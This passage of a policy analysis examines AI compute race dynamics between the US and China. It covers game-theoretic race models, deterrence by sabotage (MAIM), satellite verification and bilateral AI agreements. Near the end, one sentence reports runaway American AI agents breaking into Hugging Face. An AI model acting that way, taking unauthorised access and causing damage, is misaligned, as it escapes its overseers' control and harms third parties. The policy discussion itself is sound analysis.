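| Directed purchasing | A guaranteed market, so that SMIC and Huawei can expand | 2027–2028 |
| Chip funds | More DUV factories and Chinese high-bandwidth memory | About 2028 |
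| EUV project | Advanced chips made without foreign machines | Early 2030s at best |

The five-year plan isn't in the table because it works through the other instruments. Admitting all the H200s would only lower the ratio to between 9 and 13 to one. The other measures can raise China's share only if Chinese output grows faster than worldwide sales of AI computing power, which have been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Huawei's own plans don't suggest a quick recovery. The roadmap it published in September 2025 schedules a chip with the H100's 8-bit speed for the end of 2027, five years after Nvidia released the H100.

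### State programmes elsewhere

Other governments are also paying for AI compute, on a much smaller scale. The table compares their plans with Colossus 2's 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

| Programme | Money | Compute | Compared with Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union, AI gigafactories | €20 billion fund for four or five sites | About 100,000 advanced chips per site, planned | 15% per site |
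| Japan, ABCI 3.0 | Separate from a ¥10 trillion plan for AI and chips to 2030 | 6,128 H200s, running | 0.4% |
| India, IndiaAI Mission | ₹10,372 crore ($1.2 billion) over five years | About 38,000 processors | At most 2.5% |
| United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia | State-backed companies G42 and Humain | Up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s each, licensed in November 2025 | 5% each |

Together, the European gigafactories would have 60% to 80% of Colossus 2's computing power if they use chips like Nvidia's Blackwell. They would open several years later, and each would serve many companies and researchers.

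Japan's ¥10 trillion plan, spread over seven years, comes to about 0.23% of GDP a year, more than half the Manhattan Project's peak share of US GDP. Most of the attention has gone to chipmaking, especially Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 that hopes to mass-produce leading-edge chips in 2027. Rapidus received an EUV machine from ASML in December 2024. China began trying to build its own EUV machine in 2019 and still has only a prototype.

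India's programme rents its processors to start-ups and researchers at subsidised prices, which makes sense for a country that mainly wants more people to be able to use AI.

The Gulf states have the money and energy to build on a much larger scale. Abu Dhabi plans a 5-gigawatt campus, about five times Colossus 2's power, and OpenAI is a partner in its first gigawatt. But the chips are American, and the November 2026 rule requires a licence to send advanced ones to the United Arab Emirates unless everyone in the deal has prior approval. How fast the campus grows will therefore depend partly on the US government.

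## How rival states respond

China has too few AI chips to match an American crash programme directly. It could instead speed up its own work, steal American results, sabotage American data centres, or offer to hold back if the United States did the same. Its choice would affect how long an American lead lasted and whether anyone had time to use it carefully.

### A race in which precautions cost speed

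*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, the result is a disaster for everyone.

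A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the United States has a capability of 1.2, China has 0.8, and enmity is 0.8, so each side values the other's success at 0.2. Both sides know these figures.

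1. If the United States chose a safety level of 0.6, its score would be 0.6. China could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, which would be worth almost 0.2 to it. Letting the United States win would be worth only 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, so China would cut corners.
2. If the United States chose 0.5, its score would be 0.7. China would have to cut its safety below 0.1 to win, and letting the United States win is already worth 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. China has nothing to gain by cutting corners.

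The United States therefore settles on 0.5 and wins, with a 50% chance of disaster. In general, when capabilities are public,

leader's safety = gap in capability / enmity

up to a maximum of 1. A crash programme can widen the gap, but it may also make the rival more hostile or push it to catch up:

| What happens | Gap | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |
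| The programme widens the gap and China doesn't react | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 25% |
| China becomes more hostile | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% |
| China becomes more hostile and restores the old gap | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| China becomes more hostile and halves the old gap | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

The same programme could halve the risk or greatly increase it, depending on the rival. If enmity rises to 1, the programme makes the race safer only once the gap exceeds 0.5.

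Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger depends on how much the teams know. The next table gives the average chance of disaster when enmity is 0.8 and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own | 27% | 60% |
| Everyone's | 35% | 60% |

A team that doesn't know its position in the race gains little by cutting corners on safety when capabilities vary widely, but a leader that can see a rival close behind has to take risks to stay ahead. Merging teams usually reduces the danger, which supports both a single national project and an international one.

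The percentages aren't forecasts, because nobody can measure enmity or capability on these scales. The model also leaves out much of what a government would care about. Capability comes from luck instead of spending, and teams can't improve their precautions without slowing down. They choose only once and can't spy on each other. They also can't make agreements, which makes the model too pessimistic, or attack each other, which makes it too optimistic.

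### The case for getting ahead

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, oppose racing but first set out the case for it. It depends on four assumptions:

- Developers can build AGI soon.
- A state that controls AGI when its competitors don't can dominate them, which strategists call a decisive strategic advantage.
- A nation's security depends on who gets that advantage.
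- Some other state is racing, or probably will.

Supporters have further reasons for speed. AGI could cure diseases and raise incomes, so they would rather have it sooner. Researchers may need more capable systems to learn how to control them, and such systems could do some of that research. If AI speeds up its own development, a small lead could become a very large one.

Aschenbrenner adds that the leading country can use part of its lead for safety work. In the race model, this corresponds to a gap large enough to allow complete safety. In practice, the US lead would be limited to a little over a year, since Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months and consolidation might add half a year. Any delay for safety work would shorten that lead by the same amount, and a successful theft could eliminate the rest.

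Rendall and colleagues think Aschenbrenner assumes too much. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, then persuade or force Beijing to accept American safety rules. Its government would also have to want to use the lead for safety, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration. The voluntary September accord is a small sign that the administration does care about safety. A lead would let the United States be more cautious, but a project set up for speed would be under pressure to keep going.

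### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence also make the race self-defeating. In their view, racing makes sense only if superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, including the ability to defeat a nuclear deterrent, and if governments understand this. But under those conditions, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and would have a reason to attack before the project succeeded.

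Katzke and Futerman consider three ways in which the United States could avoid a serious risk of war. China might not understand what superintelligence means, in which case the United States has no need to race. The United States might hide its progress, which would be hard because the project needs enormous buildings and amounts of electricity. Or China might think it could win, in which case the race would be too close to leave time for caution. Spying leads to a similar problem, because if China can steal the work, the American lead disappears, and if it can't, it has more reason to attack.

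Two dangers would remain even without a war. One is losing control of the AI. An advantage is likely to be decisive only if AI improves very quickly, which would give researchers the least time to work out how to control it. The other is the concentration of power at home, which could end the democracy the project was meant to protect.

The two sides of this debate disagree about what kind of game the states are playing. These are the payoffs each side uses to illustrate its view:

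| Game | Both hold back | You race alone | Both race | Your rival races alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (the case for racing) | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Trust dilemma (Katzke and Futerman) | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing pays whatever the rival does. In the trust dilemma, a state does best by holding back if its rival holds back, so its choice depends on how far it trusts the rival. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, a state with Katzke and Futerman's payoffs should also hold back when

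10p > 2p + (1 − p), or p > 1/9

It therefore needs only to think there is an 11% chance that the rival will hold back, so they believe an agreement could work even if inspectors missed some violations.

But the threshold depends heavily on the payoffs, and an example in their own paper suggests a much higher one. In it, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If a Chinese success is as bad as losing control, a government that cares only about its own survival will build it. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too.

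Katzke and Futerman could reply that the 10% leaves out war and the loss of democracy. If a race had a 50% chance of ending in some catastrophe, a government would need to be only 50% sure that its rival would also hold back. The central disagreement is therefore about how dangerous it is to win. People who think AI will be easy to control prefer winning alone to mutual restraint, so for them the race is still a prisoner's dilemma. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, reached a similar result for the think tank RAND, using game models in which adding risks shared by all states could create conditions for cooperation.

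Katzke and Futerman's argument also covers only a race for a decisive weapon. They don't object to a government building more compute for ordinary economic and military reasons. But a rival would see the same data centres going up in either case, so it might respond as if the programme were a bid for dominance.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of attack could deter states from seeking dominance through AI. If one state tried, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and perhaps going as far as bombing data centres. Each state would expect this, so none would try. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

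Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a state has to act before its rival succeeds, so it must judge from incomplete evidence how close the rival is. It could attack a harmless project or wait too long to stop a dangerous one. Under nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a state threatens to punish an attack that everybody would notice. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) assessed MAIM for RAND. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes replacing threats of preventive war with mutual restraint, assurance, and societies better able to withstand shocks.

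Past decisions about nuclear sites give some idea of when states carry out such attacks. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007, and neither country could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear sites before the first Chinese test in 1964 but decided against it. It also did not attack Soviet nuclear plants in the late 1940s, when it had the only atomic bombs.

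China and the United States can now destroy each other's cities. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either starting a war over activity that looks harmless, especially since many politicians still regard superintelligence as science fiction. They think an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. A cyberattack carries less risk of nuclear war, but experts disagree about whether it would stop a project. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, think mutual sabotage probably wouldn't work.

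Sabotage is more likely to delay a project than to end it, but an attack that disabled the main site for six months would cancel out the half-year that consolidation might save. Such an attack would be easier if the government gathered its chips at one site than if it left them where companies have put them.

### What satellites can see

The Manhattan Project kept its plants secret from the public, but a compute programme couldn't hide its buildings. Epoch AI can already estimate the power of the largest private data centres from outside, and a government with its own satellites and spies can presumably do better.

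A project to build chipmaking equipment is much easier to hide, as China did with its prototype EUV machine for most of a year.

Visible sites make sabotage easier to plan, but they also make compliance with an agreement easier to check. Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections that reveal enough to confirm a state's compliance may also reveal information that weakens its security. Satellites largely avoid this problem because they show rivals only what they could already see.

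It is much harder to tell from a building what its chips are doing. Companies use the same kinds of chips, often at the same sites, to train frontier models and to serve customers, so a data centre training a dangerous model looks the same from space as one answering questions. That now casts doubt on Katzke and Futerman's expectation that a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. Two governments could use satellites to check a limit on the size of sites, but such a limit would also restrict ordinary AI services. To check a limit on training runs, they would need inspectors inside the data centres or monitoring built into the chips, which could expose commercial and military secrets.

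Better technology would also make any fixed limit on power outdated. Suppose algorithms improve fivefold a year and chips do 40% more computation per watt each year. A capability that takes a 1-gigawatt site today would then take

1,000 / (5 × 1.4) ≈ 140 megawatts

next year and about 20 megawatts the year after, which is an ordinary size for a data centre. An agreement could hold back the most advanced AI for longer, because that will probably keep needing very large sites, but it couldn't stop other countries from reaching today's capabilities later. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that more efficient algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make control harder. Governments could also count chips as they leave the factory, since few companies make them, though this will get harder as China's own production grows.

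In the race model, teams take more risks when they can see each other's capabilities. Satellites may not have the same effect, because they mainly show hardware and rivals could still misjudge each other's algorithms. The model also leaves out agreements, where seeing the other side may help most.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

The public evidence suggests that China's government isn't racing. Rendall and colleagues point out that neither China nor the United States shows the secrecy or technology controls that marked the race for nuclear weapons. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence comes almost entirely from people and organisations linked to the United States. Much of the lobbying comes from American technology companies, which gain if their government fears falling behind.

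China's emphasis on adoption and its limits on imported Nvidia chips fit this view.

Chinese companies have stated more ambitious goals than the government has. DeepSeek says it aims to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive said in September 2025 that the company's ultimate goal was superintelligence. The government might also be hiding its plans, as it hid the lithography project. But a secret training run on the scale of the American frontier would need a large part of the country's AI chips, and outsiders would probably notice when companies lost them. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, thinks China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up, according to *US, China plan AI incident channel*, an article by the American state broadcaster Voice of America. That belief could lead China to change its aims, and an American crash programme would give it a strong reason to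 do so.

The Manhattan Project shows how a state can misjudge a rival. Its scientists feared that Germany would get the bomb first, and with good reason, because chemists had discovered fission in Berlin and Germany had some of the world's best physicists. But in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb wouldn't be ready in time to affect the war. Germany continued only a small programme, whose reactor never achieved a chain reaction.

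The Allies didn't know this, and in 1943 they sabotaged and then bombed a Norwegian plant that supplied German physicists with heavy water for a reactor. In November 1944, American investigators following the Allied armies found papers in Strasbourg showing how far behind Germany was. This removed the original reason for the American bomb programme, but the programme continued. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos soon afterwards because that reason had gone, but almost everyone else stayed, and the United States used the bomb on Japan.

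Governments have also underestimated how quickly a rival was advancing. American intelligence analysts expected the first Soviet atomic test around 1953, but it came in 1949. American politicians later feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, but by late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that it had only a handful. Satellites could also correct mistaken estimates of a rival's data centres, provided that leaders were willing to change course.

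### Keeping options open

Some strategists want the United States to avoid choosing between racing and restraint for now. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises RAND's "Freedom of Action" strategy, published in September. It would fund AI safety, efforts to understand who has how much compute, ways to check agreements, and emergency plans. RAND compares seven broader strategies, including American dominance, joint development with China, a worldwide halt, and stopping American frontier development while destroying foreign programmes.

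The best strategy depends on things nobody knows. A crash programme makes most sense if very dangerous AI is still far off, rivals wouldn't keep to limits, and one country can gain a decisive lead. If rivals can quickly copy or steal each advance, the programme is much less useful. If very dangerous AI is close, the programme may make it arrive sooner.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks the United States is now following another of RAND's seven strategies, acceleration. He compares this to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also written for RAND, proposes a related approach. It would prioritise making the AI industry harder to disrupt and preparing for rivals' AI weapons, rather than trying to win the race or slow it down.

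Keeping options open is sensible when so much is uncertain, but it costs money and may not look neutral to a rival. Some power plants and chip factories take so long to build that a government would have to order them now to be able to start a crash programme in 2029. China might regard those orders as the start of the programme. Spending on ways to check compliance with agreements is less likely to provoke China and would be useful under several of the strategies.

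### Joint projects and calls to slow down

A joint project would do the most to remove the race. Rendall and colleagues describe proposals to put advanced AI research under an international monopoly, modelled on the American Baruch Plan of 1946. The plan would have given a United Nations authority control of all dangerous nuclear activity. The United States would have given up its bombs only after the system was working, and the Soviet Union refused to accept inspections while the Americans kept their bombs. The United States had a monopoly on the bomb until 1949 but failed to turn its lead into an agreement, which is a poor precedent for Aschenbrenner's plan to negotiate from strength.

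A joint AI project with China would also be hard to defend in American politics. On current estimates of each country's AI chips, China would contribute only 6% to 8% of the pooled compute. American politicians would have to explain why it should have a real share in the results after years of export controls meant to prevent that. Rendall and colleagues think joint safety research might succeed even if more ambitious plans fail. Such research would make it more likely that whoever builds superintelligence first knows how to control it.

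Calls to slow down grew much louder in 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in "We Must Pace the Frontier" that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate on the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate globally. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceXAI's Elon Musk endorsed the idea. Global cooperation matters because a six-month pause by American companies alone would use up nearly all of a seven-month lead.

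In November, Wang published an essay doubting that people could keep control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded by calling for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. President Trump, who opposes international controls, told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that month that the technology was "almost completely good" but needed watching.

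### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China started with a narrow question in 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said one aim was to keep the most powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state groups.

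The United States and China took a further step towards cooperating on AI when Xi visited Washington in September. Statements from both governments, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), announced a channel for reporting incidents and regular talks on AI's risks and benefits. The White House expected the next meeting by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

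One weakness of deterrence by sabotage is that a government may not know who attacked it, and the incident channel could help with this. If a runaway American agent, like the ones that broke into Hugging Face in July, damaged a Chinese data centre, Beijing could easily mistake the damage for deliberate sabotage and retaliate. A quick warning from Washington might prevent that, if Beijing believed it.

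Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to tell each other about. The United States has started on the first task through its Super Intelligence Force, which has told AI labs to report incidents. McGuire thinks the September agreement may be close to the most the two countries can manage for now.

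Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that before travelling to Shenzhen in November, Bessent said neither the United States nor China should have illusions about their differences. He wanted the two countries to use the talks to prevent misunderstandings and share good ways of testing advanced models. After the meeting, he said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this.

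Neither the United States nor China has announced a limit on compute, training runs or the size of data centres, or a way to verify compliance with one. A crash programme by either country would break no agreement with the other.
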